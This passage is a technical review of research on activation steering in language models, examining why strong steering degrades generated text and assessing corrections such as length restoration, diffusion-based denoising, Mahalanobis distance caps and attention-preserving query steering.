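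The downstream test scored best on planted pathways made of new units that are normally silent, but these are an easy case. Holding those units in range switches them off, which nearly matches Liu and Chen's definition of a wrong-mechanism success, and they treat this case as a basic check. The in-range pathways are a harder test, and results on them were unreliable. Results improved in most cases when downstream activity was first moved toward similar natural activity. This raised AUROC on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B from 0.63 to 0.85, but on the gender task in the same model, AUROC only reached 0.48.

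They also checked harmless divergence in a small synthetic network. With the threshold set to catch 90% of pernicious cases, the three site distances wrongly flagged 93% to 100% of null-space changes. The method from Grant and colleagues flagged 4%, and the downstream test flagged none.

### What unmodified models show

Liu and Chen applied the downstream test to the same four models without planted pathways. They counted successful interventions that scored above 1, meaning that unusual neuron activity supplied more than one typical natural margin. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes from ordinary interventions scored above 1. For difference-of-means additions the figure was at most 0.2%, and in Qwen2.5-7B it was zero.

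Liu and Chen found possible cases in Qwen2.5-7B when they forced DAS to avoid the direction it would normally use and the main direction of natural variation. On agreement, 49 of 154 successes scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on gender. The same restriction produced no such cases among 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B, including those on a third task. The Qwen cases involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may compensate when the test restricts earlier ones, which can distort the score.

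The low rates also depend on what the test can detect. A score above 1 identified 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathway was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range. Ordinary interventions in these models therefore rarely depend on single neurons leaving their ranges, but they could depend on unusual combinations of neuron values far more often than the test detects.

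### From wrong mechanisms to ruined text

Some long steps have no effect, while some short ones activate pathways that natural inputs never use. The common explanation, that later layers compute unreliably on activations outside the natural region, is therefore too broad as a general rule. It needs to specify which departures cause trouble, and distance at the steering site is a poor guide to that. The planted pathways prove that the trouble can occur, but they can't show how common it is in unmodified models.

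None of this establishes that unreliability ruins strongly steered text, because the benchmark tests only one choice between two words. It labels an intervention pernicious if it produces "she" through a hidden pathway and genuine if it produces "she" normally, regardless of whether the text is readable. The interventions also change only one token's activation, whereas operators often steer every token of a long answer, which could trigger abnormal activity much more often.

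A more direct test would steer a model until its writing becomes incoherent, then keep neurons in later layers within their natural ranges while the steered model continues writing. If coherence returned, abnormal neuron activity would be a likely cause of the damage. But restricting the neurons may also weaken the steering, which could restore coherence by itself, so researchers would need to compare the result with weaker steering that produces the same amount of the trait. If coherence didn't return, unusual combinations of neuron activity could still be responsible, even with each neuron in its natural range.

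## Does moving steered activations back repair the text?

Distance and damage both grow with the coefficient, so their correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other. A better test is to steer the model, move the steered activations back toward natural ones, and check whether the text recovers. If it recovers while the trait stays just as strong, leaving the natural distribution probably caused some of the damage. Researchers have tried restoring each activation's original length, pulling the whole activation toward natural ones with a diffusion model, and capping the coefficient so that the activation never moves too far from them.

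A fair test of a correction keeps the trait equally strong, because weaker steering usually gives better text anyway. Macocco and colleagues found that steering methods that worked well generally made the text considerably less fluent. Suppose plain steering scores 60 for the trait and 50 for fluency, and a correction changes these to 40 and 70. Lowering the steering coefficient might have given the same result, so the correction should be compared with plain steering that also scores 40 for the trait. Otherwise, a correction can look successful because it has undone the steering. The 64-component paths that Oozeer and colleagues tested kept the output close to natural, but on the weekdays task they mostly failed to produce the intended answer.

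### Restoring the original length

Aparin and Gaintseva steered seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, toward truthfulness, positive sentiment (using two datasets) and non-toxic writing. They changed the residual stream at every token, three quarters of the way through each model, and compared six steering methods.

| Variant | How it sets the direction | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
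| Plain addition | Adds the same vector to every token | Usually grows |
| Rescaled addition | Same as plain addition | Original |
| Matched addition | Picks a coefficient for each token to reach a chosen concept score | Usually grows |
| Strict rotation | Same as matched addition | Original |
| Scaled rotation | Same as matched addition | Original times a chosen factor |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Turns every token by the same angle | Original |

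To change the concept score (the cosine with the steering direction) from $c$ to $\gamma$, matched addition uses the coefficient

$$\alpha = \gamma r\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}} - rc$$

where $r$ is the activation's length. For an activation of length 100 that starts perpendicular to the steering direction, a score of 0.3 takes a coefficient of 31 and gives a length of 105. A score of 0.7 takes 98 and gives 140, so it corresponds to adding a vector about as long as the activation itself.

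Rescaling doesn't remove the concept. Simple classifiers trained to tell positive from negative examples did almost equally well on full activations and on activations rescaled to length one. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on one dataset was 92.5% with full activations and 92.4% with rescaled ones. A classifier given only the length got 53.4%, close to guessing.

Plain and rescaled addition produce activations with the same direction at every token, differing only in length. At most steering strengths, they performed almost identically on the steering tasks and on perplexity, measured on 200 Wikipedia passages. So for ordinary additive steering, shrinking the activation back to its original length doesn't repair much. This is roughly what we would expect if the change of direction causes most of the damage, because normalisation layers give the next block the same input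 at either length.

Strict rotation and matched addition also differ only in length, but this time their results differed greatly. At high concept scores, strict rotation had much higher perplexity and lost more accuracy on MMLU than matched addition, even though it kept every activation at its natural length. Aparin and Gaintseva then varied the length directly while keeping the concept score fixed. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

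| Concept score | 0.9 times original length | Original length | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a score of 0.7, lengthening activations by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and the longest setting was the best in all 70 runs. Weaker steering doesn't explain the improvement, because the gain on the steering tasks rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Perplexity was still falling at the longest setting, so the best length may be greater.

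These results are strong evidence against the claim that abnormal length ruins the text. A 40% increase in length is more than three standard deviations for generated tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet letting activations grow did less harm than keeping them at their natural length. Length is clearly not the main problem at this strength, since perplexity at the best setting is still more than 80 times its normal value. Steering also improved task performance less at 0.7 than at 0.5, so few operators would want to steer that hard.

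Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that extra length helps because an activation's length partly determines how much information it can carry. If strong steering has to fit the concept into a fixed length, less room is left for everything else the token needs to represent. They don't test this hypothesis separately, but the geometry is consistent with it in one respect. At a score of 0.7, strict rotation shrinks the content perpendicular to the steering direction to about 71% of its original size, while making the activation 20% longer keeps about 86% and matched addition keeps all of it.

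However, normalisation removes the extra length from the next block's input, so the length can matter only by reducing later blocks' influence on the activation. If those blocks respond badly to the steered direction, lengthening the activation would limit the harm they do, so the same result is compatible with later layers becoming unreliable.

Length also mattered much more for strict rotation than for rescaled addition, which is odd. One possible reason is the first token, whose activation is very large in many models. Adding a fixed vector barely changes that activation's direction, but a method that forces every token to the same concept score turns it as far as any other token's. Fixed-angle rotation also turns it, and at high concept scores fixed-angle rotation had much higher perplexity than rescaled addition, even though both methods preserve length and had the same average score.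 Repeating the comparisons without steering the first token would test this explanation.

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that preserving length is essential and that smaller models are especially sensitive to changes in it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also reports better fluency after restoring the length, but its method includes a limit on how far the activation can move along the steering direction and a penalty for repeated words. The test switches all three measures on or off together. Because a repetition penalty can improve fluency without changing the steered activation, the gain can't be attributed to restoring the length.

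### Denoising the whole activation

Luo and colleagues try to correct direction as well as length, using the diffusion model they trained on natural activations. They apply it to each steered token in these steps:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation as usual.
2. Standardise the result, so that each coordinate is on the scale of natural activations.
3. Mix it half and half with random noise.
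4. Remove the noise in 20 small steps, following the diffusion model's predictions.
5. Convert the result back to the original scale and pass it to the next layer.

The noise hides the finer details of the steered activation, and the diffusion model fills them in with values typical of natural activations. Large-scale features, including most of the intended trait, should remain. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model correct more of the activation but loses more of the original.

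The group tested this on three kinds of steering, comparing trait and fluency scores over a range of coefficients. For sentiment, they added difference-of-means vectors to Llama-8B and had it continue 1,000 neutral openings. They scored sentiment with a classifier and fluency with the model's own predictions. At matched sentiment, the denoised runs were more fluent for both positive and negative steering.

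They also steered the same model with 500 random features from a sparse autoencoder, using five instructions for each. A language model scored the text on fluency and on how well it matched the feature's description (the concept score). Denoising again improved fluency at the same concept score. It also did so when they steered the chat version of the model toward evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, with 200 answers for each, although the diffusion model was trained on the base version's activations.

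The judge's fluency scores are probably reliable enough for this kind of comparison. Macocco and colleagues checked a judge that also used a three-point scale. Its fluency score matched a human's in 1,004 of 1,188 cases and differed by two points in only 15.

Even so, denoising didn't make very strong steering safe. Luo and colleagues give sample outputs from plain and denoised runs with similar fluency.

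| Task | Coefficient, plain | Coefficient, denoised | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | Equal |
| Autoencoder features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2 |
| Evil persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 out of 100 for both |

In the persona example, denoising allowed a coefficient 1.5 times as large before fluency fell to 34. At that level, the text conveyed more evil but was barely coherent. Some sentiment samples improved more clearly. In one, the government planned to build "a new 1" followed by a long run of zeros without denoising, and a railway line with it.

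### What else denoising changes

The larger coefficients could mean that denoising weakens the vector. How much it does so depends on the direction, which we can calculate for an ideal case. Suppose natural activations are Gaussian and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ along some direction, after standardising. If the diffusion model is perfect, the fraction of an added step that survives half noise is

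$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

| Natural standard deviation | Share of the added step that survives |
|---|---|
| 5 | 98% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10% |

Denoising therefore keeps most of a step along directions where activations vary widely and removes most of a step along narrow ones. For example, if a vector goes 1.8 units along a direction with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.6 units along one with a standard deviation of 0.2, denoising leaves about 1.61 and 0.12 units. The vector's Mahalanobis length falls from 3.1 to 1.0, while its ordinary length falls by only about 15%.

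Comparing denoised and plain runs with equally strong traits rules out the possibility that denoising only shrinks the whole vector. That would be the same as lowering the coefficient, so both kinds of run would be equally fluent. The comparison doesn't rule out a change in what the vector contains. The narrow part in the example could have come from an accidental difference between the two sets of texts, such as their length. Removing it could then improve the writing even if the later layers handled unfamiliar activations well.

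A useful control would be to average the changes that remain after denoising across many tokens, then add that average as a fixed vector. If this worked as well as denoising, most of the gain would come from a better vector. If denoising still did better, adjusting each activation individually would matter too. Luo and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

There is evidence that the quality of the learned distribution matters. Diffusion models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, trained on activations from Llama-1B, were each used to correct sentiment steering with the same amount of noise. Models trained with more compute gave better results on both sentiment and fluency. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, which is where we would expect correction to help most. Because the amount of noise was constant, noise alone probably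 doesn't explain the improvement. But a better diffusion model also preserves more of the prompt's content and more of the steered trait, so the trend doesn't establish that moving activations closer to the natural distribution caused the improvement.

The group also doesn't report how far the steered activations were from natural ones before and after denoising. The interpretation depends on denoising having brought them closer, which is plausible given how the procedure works but isn't shown.

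Because the diffusion model receives one token at a time, it can't correct an activation that would be natural in other text but doesn't fit the text it's in. The noise may worsen the mismatch by replacing details specific to this text with details typical of others. Any damage that remains after denoising could therefore come from a poor fit with the context, so it wouldn't show that departures from the natural distribution are harmless. Luo and colleagues suggest also giving the diffusion model the unsteered activation to preserve more information.

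*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) takes a related approach, using a model whose own layers convert activations into a sparse code and keep only the strongest features. This filtering can discard unusual components that steering introduces. In the same kind of test, the model reached a peak concept score of about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary model, and lost fluency more gradually. However, because the whole model is different, its better results could come from other effects of the design or from steering vectors that suit it better.

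### The same correction in protein models

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, ran some of the checks that the language experiments lack. A protein language model predicts the amino acids in a protein much as a language model predicts words. Hinjos and Urcelay steered a small one, ESM-2-8M, toward higher or lower hydrophobicity (the tendency to repel water), electric charge and instability. In each of 30 rounds, the model rewrote a random 10% of the sequence under steering. After steering each activation, they rescaled it to its original length, so only its direction changed.

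The diffusion model's prediction error measures typicality and is higher for unusual activations. For hydrophobicity, the error rose from 0.869 without steering to 1.743 at the strongest setting. One round of denoising brought it back to 0.944, removing more than 90% of the increase.

Denoising also made steering more effective, so it evidently doesn't always weaken a steering vector's effect. At a strength of 0.257, sequences steered up and sequences steered down differed by only 0.08 on the hydrophobicity scale without denoising, but by 1.58 with it. At the strongest setting, the difference was 1.40 without denoising and 3.38 with it.

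They also ran the procedure at a coefficient of zero, which leaves the model unsteered. Rewriting without correction moved hydrophobicity toward the middle, up by 0.35 in proteins that started low and down by 0.28 in those that started high. With denoising, it rose in both groups, by 1.15 in the first and 0.54 in the second. The diffusion model was shifting sequences toward the amino acids typical under its learned distribution, so its corrections add a bias even without steering. Researchers who compared only steered runs of a language model could mistake such a bias for a stronger or weaker trait.

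Hinjos and Urcelay measured quality by a second model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the sequence would fold into a definite shape. Denoising made activations typical again but did not change this confidence in these experiments. However, steering had not caused the poor quality. Rewriting alone cut the average confidence from between 0.37 and 0.65, depending on the set of proteins, to between 0.23 and 0.32, and stronger steering barely changed it further. Because there was almost no steering damage to repair, the lack of improvement is not good evidence against the common explanation.

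Another experiment started with short random protein sequences and steered by setting a single autoencoder feature to a chosen value. Even when the feature was left alone, denoising raised fold confidence from 0.15 to 0.25. Since denoising can improve quality when there is no steering damage, an improvement isn't enough to show that it repaired any. In the language model, denoising unsteered activations slightly worsened next-word prediction. That makes the problem less worrying for Luo and colleagues, though measuring how denoising unsteered activations affects the fluency of generated text would settle it more directly.

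The restored typicality also didn't last. When Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished amino acid sequences back into the model, the sequences generated with the correction produced activations no more typical than those generated without it. The same could happen in a language model, which computes new activations from the words it writes, so correcting the activations at the current token doesn't guarantee that the text that follows will be natural.

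### Capping the distance

Vogels and colleagues keep steering from moving activations too far, instead of correcting them afterwards. They collect prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour and compute the Mahalanobis distances of their last-token activations. They set the limit $\epsilon$ to the 95th percentile of those distances. At each token, they use the largest steering coefficient that keeps the steered activation within the limit.

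As with any Mahalanobis distance, the squared distance after adding $\alpha v$ is a quadratic, $a\alpha^2 + b\alpha + d^2(h)$, where $d(h)$ is the distance before steering. The method calculates it only in the principal components it keeps. Setting it equal to $\epsilon^2$ and taking the larger solution gives

$$\alpha = \frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2-4a\,(d^2(h)-\epsilon^2)}}{2a}$$

For example, suppose there are two components and the squared distance is $4-4\alpha+2\alpha^2$. The 95th percentile of the squared distance for a two-dimensional Gaussian is about 6, so the largest coefficient $\alpha$ that stays within it is about 2.4.

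Sometimes no coefficient works, because the line along the steering vector misses the target region. The method then uses $\alpha=-b/2a$, which gets as close as possible. For example, if the squared distance were $12-4\alpha+2\alpha^2$, this would give a coefficient of 1 and a squared distance of 10, still outside the limit. In-Distribution Steering therefore doesn't guarantee an in-distribution activation, even in the components it checks. It also doesn't limit how far steering can move the activation in the components it ignores.

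The group compared this with fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, an earlier method that adapts the coefficient at each token but has no distance limit. They tested six models on open-ended questions about hallucination, preference for immediate rewards, and refusal. The effect score is the share of previously unsuitable answers that steering corrected. If steering makes answers worse overall, the score is negative and shows the proportion of suitable answers lost. The table averages the results over the models and datasets.

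| Method | Effect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Distance limit | 0.55 | 4.75 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 0.32 | 4.29 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.57 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.66 |

The distance limit gave a much larger steering effect, with slightly higher perplexity than either fixed coefficient. This makes it a useful steering method, but the higher perplexity means the result isn't evidence that staying closer to natural activations improved the text. Testing that would require comparing perplexity at the same steering effect.

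In four combinations of model and dataset, the distance limit and a fixed coefficient had effect scores within 0.02 of each other. In the three that involved refusal, the fixed coefficient had lower perplexity. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, a coefficient of 1 scored 0.93 with a perplexity of 6.86, while the limit scored 0.92 with 7.85. In the fourth, on immediate rewards, the limit had lower perplexity, at 3.98 against 4.26. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, especially as perplexity is a poor guide to fluency across different methods, but these results show no consistent benefit from the limit.

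The methods also differ in total strength. Vogels and colleagues report coefficients for Gemma-2-2B averaged over all layers and tokens. A fixed coefficient of 1 averaged 0.08, which suggests that it applied to about 8% of layer-token combinations, while the distance-limited method averaged between 0.12 and 0.33. Some of the distance-limited method's larger effect could come from adding more steering in more places. That method also steers only at layers where the vector separates the two kinds of prompt well, a choice unrelated to distance.

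MERA is a partial test of whether adapting the coefficient to each token is enough by itself. It collapsed on refusal questions in several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, its perplexity reached 27.5 and it eliminated the desired answers, while the distance limit kept perplexity at 5.4 and scored 0.86. Adapting to each token therefore doesn't protect the text by itself. But in Gemma-2-2B, MERA's average coefficient on refusal was 0.28, more than twice the distance limit's 0.12, so its collapse there may only show that it steered too hard. On immediate rewards, where the limit's average coefficient was slightly higher than MERA's, the two methods' perplexities were almost equal. The target method that Herbster and colleagues tested also adapts to each token without a distance limit, and its coherence was close to that of plain addition.

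Changing the limit would have been more informative. Vogels and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-2B and found that a looser limit slightly increased the steering effect, but they don't report perplexity. If distance causes damage, loosening the limit should raise perplexity, and should raise it more than using a larger fixed coefficient to get the same increase in effect.

### Corrections of equal size in other directions

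The most important control would change the activation by the same amount without making it more natural. For the distance limit, researchers could record the coefficients it sets and reassign them to tokens at random. The average strength and its variation would stay the same, but the coefficients would no longer depend on how far each activation was from the limit. If the text were just as good and the trait just as strong, the distance calculation would not be helping.

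Researchers could use the same idea for denoising by taking the change that the diffusion model makes at one token and applying it to another. These changes would have the same size as those in ordinary denoising and, on average, the same effect on the steering vector, but they wouldn't be tailored to the activations that received them. A random change of equal length would be a simpler control, though it could do damage of its own and make denoising look better than it is. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Vogels and colleagues ran a control of this kind.

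Aparin and Gaintseva come closest to testing this, though their experiment moves activations away from strict rotation rather than back toward natural activations. After applying strict rotation, they turned the part of each activation outside the concept direction by 0.1 or 0.2 radians (about 6 or 11 degrees), keeping the activation's length and concept score fixed. Perplexity rose by about 5% at the smaller angle and 22% at the larger one. Because length and concept score were unchanged, the damage must have come from disturbing the rest of the activation.

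The direction of the turn mattered too. At the larger angle, turning activations toward a random direction raised perplexity by 15% one way and 21% the other, while turning them toward a direction of high natural variance raised it by 43% and 32%. The more natural kind of change did more harm, the opposite of what a variance-scaled distance would predict. Lee and Heimersheim's experiments on GPT-2 showed the same pattern. These averages cover only two combinations of model and dataset for each type of direction, so the difference may not replicate. If it does, a correction could bring an activation closer to natural ones and still make the text worse, by changing parts of the activation that later layers rely on.

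## Other reasons strong steering could degrade text

Steered text can become incoherent even if no layer receives an unfamiliar activation. The steering may produce its intended effect too strongly, change features it wasn't meant to change, or draw attention away from relevant words. Early mistakes also stay in the context and can lead to more. Each explanation implies testable results that the off-distribution account doesn't.

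### When steering works too well

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse steering in a model with no later layers to confuse. Each context (the text so far) has its own vector $h$, and a matrix $W$ turns that vector into one logit per token. Steering changes the logits to

$$W(h+\alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

Each logit moves along a straight line however large $\alpha$ becomes, so the model has no region where it computes badly.

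The group assumes that training has taught the model the exact next-token probabilities of its data, and that $v$ is a difference of means. The shift in each logit then depends on the token's log-odds $M(z)$, which is the average log probability of token $z$ after texts with the concept minus its average after texts without it. The steered probabilities are

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

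Suppose the text so far is "The tenant shall pay the" and an operator steers the model toward weddings. The next word can only be "rent" (log-odds of 0), "caterer" (1) or "bride" (2).

| Coefficient | "rent" | "caterer" | "bride" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

The logit for "rent" stays constant while the other two grow, so its probability falls. The probability of "caterer" rises until the coefficient reaches about 2.25, then falls as "bride" becomes more likely. Taimeskhanov's group proves that most tokens rise and fall like this. A token gains probability only while its log-odds exceed the average under the current steered probabilities, and that average keeps rising with the coefficient. Tokens with the highest log-odds rise throughout, and those with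 the lowest fall throughout. Concept tokens peak later than the others, which leaves a useful range of coefficients where the concept is prominent but a few words don't yet dominate.

The group also proves that, for small coefficients, the model's cross-entropy on its training data rises by about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\times\text{the average variance of } M$$

where the variance is over the possible next tokens in each context. In the example the variance is 0.118, so a coefficient of 0.1 adds about 0.0006 to the loss and 0.2 adds about four times as much. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because the unsteered model already makes the best possible predictions, so its loss is at a minimum. Turner's wedding vector improved predictions on wedding-related sentences, but that doesn't contradict the theorem, which averages over all the training text.

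Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these results on eleven real models with up to 8 billion parameters. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy formed a U shape around a steering coefficient of zero, then levelled off at large coefficients. The probabilities of most tokens they tracked rose and then fell. The U shape doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because almost any smooth loss looks quadratic near its minimum. Xu and colleagues found similar curves for weight edits, but those don't distinguish between them either, because scaling up any successful intervention also strengthens its intended effect.

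When the group steered the final layer, the tokens that came to dominate generally had extreme log-odds, as the simple model predicts, but this was generally not the case when they steered intermediate layers. Later layers must therefore change the effect of a vector added at an intermediate layer, which is where operators usually steer.

Accuracy on MMLU also fell as the group steered more strongly toward "evil". The simple model gives little reason to expect this, since an evil vector should shift the answer letters A to D by similar amounts and leave their ranking unchanged. Accuracy could still drop if the model stopped answering with a letter. A strong intended effect also can't explain the *Genesis Steering* result in which the most damaging vector was the least effective at steering.

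Researchers could measure how much the intended effect alone degrades text by leaving the activations unchanged and multiplying the unsteered model's output probabilities by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$. If the resulting text were as bad as steered text with an equally strong trait, the intended effect would be enough to explain the damage. If the steered text were worse, something else would have to explain the difference.

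### Disturbing other features

An honesty vector may also change how formal the text is, or how well the model does arithmetic, if those features share part of its direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define this damage as the average squared change along feature directions other than the target:

$$J = (h'-h)^\top \Sigma_f\,(h'-h), \qquad \Sigma_f = \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$$

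Here $f$ is a feature direction. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so the group replaces $\Sigma_f$ with the average of $hh^\top$ over natural activations. This heavily penalizes changes along directions that the model uses often and strongly.

Mahalanobis distance instead gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, a 10-unit step was ten times as long by this measure on the narrow axis as on the wide one. If the activations have a mean of zero, the collateral damage of the same step is 10,000 on the wide axis and 100 on the narrow one. Under the off-distribution account, measured in the usual way, the narrow step should therefore do more harm, while under the collateral account the wide step should.

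The group's steering method fixes the activation's length and its cosine with the steering direction. Many activations meet both conditions, just as many places on a globe share a latitude. The method starts at the one nearest the original activation and moves along this "latitude" to the one with the least estimated damage. If equal-sized changes in every direction had the same estimated damage, the method would stay at its starting point, which is the activation a plain rotation (Slerp) produces.

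The group tested four chat models on six small benchmarks. At the same steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher with this method than with plain addition. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between estimated damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. But the data points came from different steering coefficients, so this correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other.

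The comparison with Slerp is a better test of the weighting. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 0.33 percentage points in any of the four models, and each method was more accurate in two. So the advantage over addition comes mostly from what the two rotation methods share. This is hard to reconcile with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that strict rotation did more harm than addition, although they compared methods at equal concept scores and Nguyen and colleagues compared them at equal steering success.

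The better evidence for collateral damage comes from the experiments in which changes along directions of natural variation did more harm than random changes of the same length. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* also found that steering could leave fluency and general ability largely intact while disturbing behaviour closely related to the target. A cleaner test would compare two vectors of equal length that produce the same amount of the trait but whose unintended parts lie along different directions, one where activations naturally vary a lot and one where they vary little.

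### Looking at the wrong words

An attention block matches queries with keys separately in each of several parts, called heads. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, a different group from the one behind the diffusion model, studied steering that adds a vector $\lambda r$ to the query. The score for token $j$ becomes

$$\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}} + \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

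where $q$ is the current token's query, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$ and $d'$ is the number of dimensions in the head. Softmax turns the scores into shares of attention and ignores any amount added equally to all of them. Steering therefore moves attention only when $r\cdot k_j$ differs between tokens.

Small differences in attention scores can matter when there are many irrelevant tokens. If the price in a maths problem scores 3 and twenty filler words each score 0, the price gets 50% of the attention. Lowering its score to 2 cuts that to 27%, although it still scores far higher than any other word.

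Real heads concentrate their attention similarly. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens, which the group calls focus tokens, typically received 80% of a head's attention. With a power-seeking vector at a strength of 4, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases, where a case is one head at one generated token.

A query affects only attention, so preventing every change in attention would also prevent the steering. The group's method, SKOP, removes only the parts of the vector that most affect the difference in score between focus tokens and the rest, and only in the 20% of heads most prone to the problem. With SKOP, the share of cases that lost 10 points or more fell to 10%.

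In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary difference-of-means methods, including plain addition to the residual stream, lowered the average score on four benchmarks by 50% to 75%. SKOP lowered it by less than 10% and kept more than 95% of the effect of ordinary query steering. SKOP's loss was somewhat larger in mathematics, where accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.6%, but ordinary query steering reduced accuracy to 22.5%.

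Unlike the denoising and distance-limit studies, these experiments also include an equal-size control. In the table, every steered run uses the original vectors on the other 80% of heads. Utility is the average accuracy on one commonsense and one mathematics benchmark.

| Vectors on the riskiest 20% of heads | Truthfulness score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No steering on any head | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Original vectors | 65.6 | 29.3 |
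| Shortened to the length of SKOP's vectors | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| SKOP's vectors | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The last two rows have vectors of the same length and almost the same steering effect, so neither a smaller addition nor a weaker trait can explain the difference in utility. The group then steered only the risky heads and split each vector into the part that SKOP keeps and the part that it removes. At equal length, steering with the kept part gave a utility of 66.9 and steering with the removed part gave 28.2, with similar truthfulness scores.

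The errors look like lapses of attention too. One maths problem gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15, and the steered model replied in fluent English that the cost wasn't provided. With ordinary query steering at a strength of 5, the model wrongly said that information was missing in 11 of 100 problems, compared with 1 under SKOP and none without steering. Longer contexts, which contain more irrelevant tokens, made retrieval worse. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens of text while following a steered formatting style, accuracy was 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP, compared with 97.8% without steering.

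It isn't clear how much of this carries over to the residual stream, where adding a vector also changes the keys, values and input to feed-forward blocks. The group's result about keys probably does. They show that adding the same vector to every token's input to an attention block changes the keys in a way that shifts all of a query's scores equally. That shift doesn't affect the softmax output, so only the change to the query can redirect attention in that block. But residual-stream steering adds the vector before normalisation, which rescales each token differently, so the result holds only approximately.

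*Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits the stored keys and values of earlier tokens to make a model write more defensive code. Values carry the information a head passes on from the tokens it attends to. Editing both keys and values cut the share of syntactically valid outputs to 27% at a coefficient of 1, while editing only the values kept it at 100% at suitable coefficients. This fits the attention account, but keys also contain a rotation that encodes each token's position, and simple addition may corrupt it. Even with only the values edited, Qwen's share of valid outputs fell to 20% at a coefficient of 3.

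To test directly whether attention causes the damage, one could add the vector to the residual stream as usual but force every head to use the attention weights from an unsteered run on the same text. Predictions should recover if attention is the cause, but much of the damage should remain if the feed-forward blocks are failing on unfamiliar activations. The SKOP experiments don't distinguish between these explanations because they did not measure how natural the steered queries were, so the part they removed could also have been the less natural one.

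### Mistakes that become context

A language model generates each token from a context that includes its own earlier output, so if steering makes it repeat a phrase once, another repetition becomes more likely. Steering also alters the keys and values at earlier positions, which continue to affect later tokens through attention.

*VeriCache* (2026) studies a different intervention, compressing the stored keys and values to save memory. The compression changed each next-token distribution by a KL divergence of about 0.023, which leaves the original model's token with roughly 98% of its usual probability. Over 250 tokens the divergence adds up to about 6, so the altered model would write the original output with a probability of around 0.25%. A good paraphrase could be just as improbable, so this doesn't mean the new text is bad. In one long coding task, however, the output began correctly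 and then degenerated.

Steering can do the same. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that constant steering can produce loops such as "Since Since Since" and proposes shrinking the coefficient as the answer gets longer. Feedback of this kind could also explain why repetition kept growing in Herbster and colleagues' ten-turn conversations.

If compounding is the main problem, intervening only once should help. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) argues that repeated additions build up across layers and tokens. To encourage step-by-step reasoning, the researchers edited the stored keys and values once, after the prompt. The single edit did better than steering at every step in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but its average advantage across all 24 was only about one percentage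 point. Steering at every step rarely did much worse than no steering, so there was little damage for the single edit to prevent.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* tests how many tokens need steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered. The paper also tests steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens. In Gemma, steering 27% of tokens this way reduced the toxicity score by 0.230, while steering a random 87% reduced it by 0.263. The effect of early steering therefore appears to last, at least in passages of up to 128 tokens. However, the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the effect of an early intervention fades during generation, and that steering only the first token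 harms quality less.

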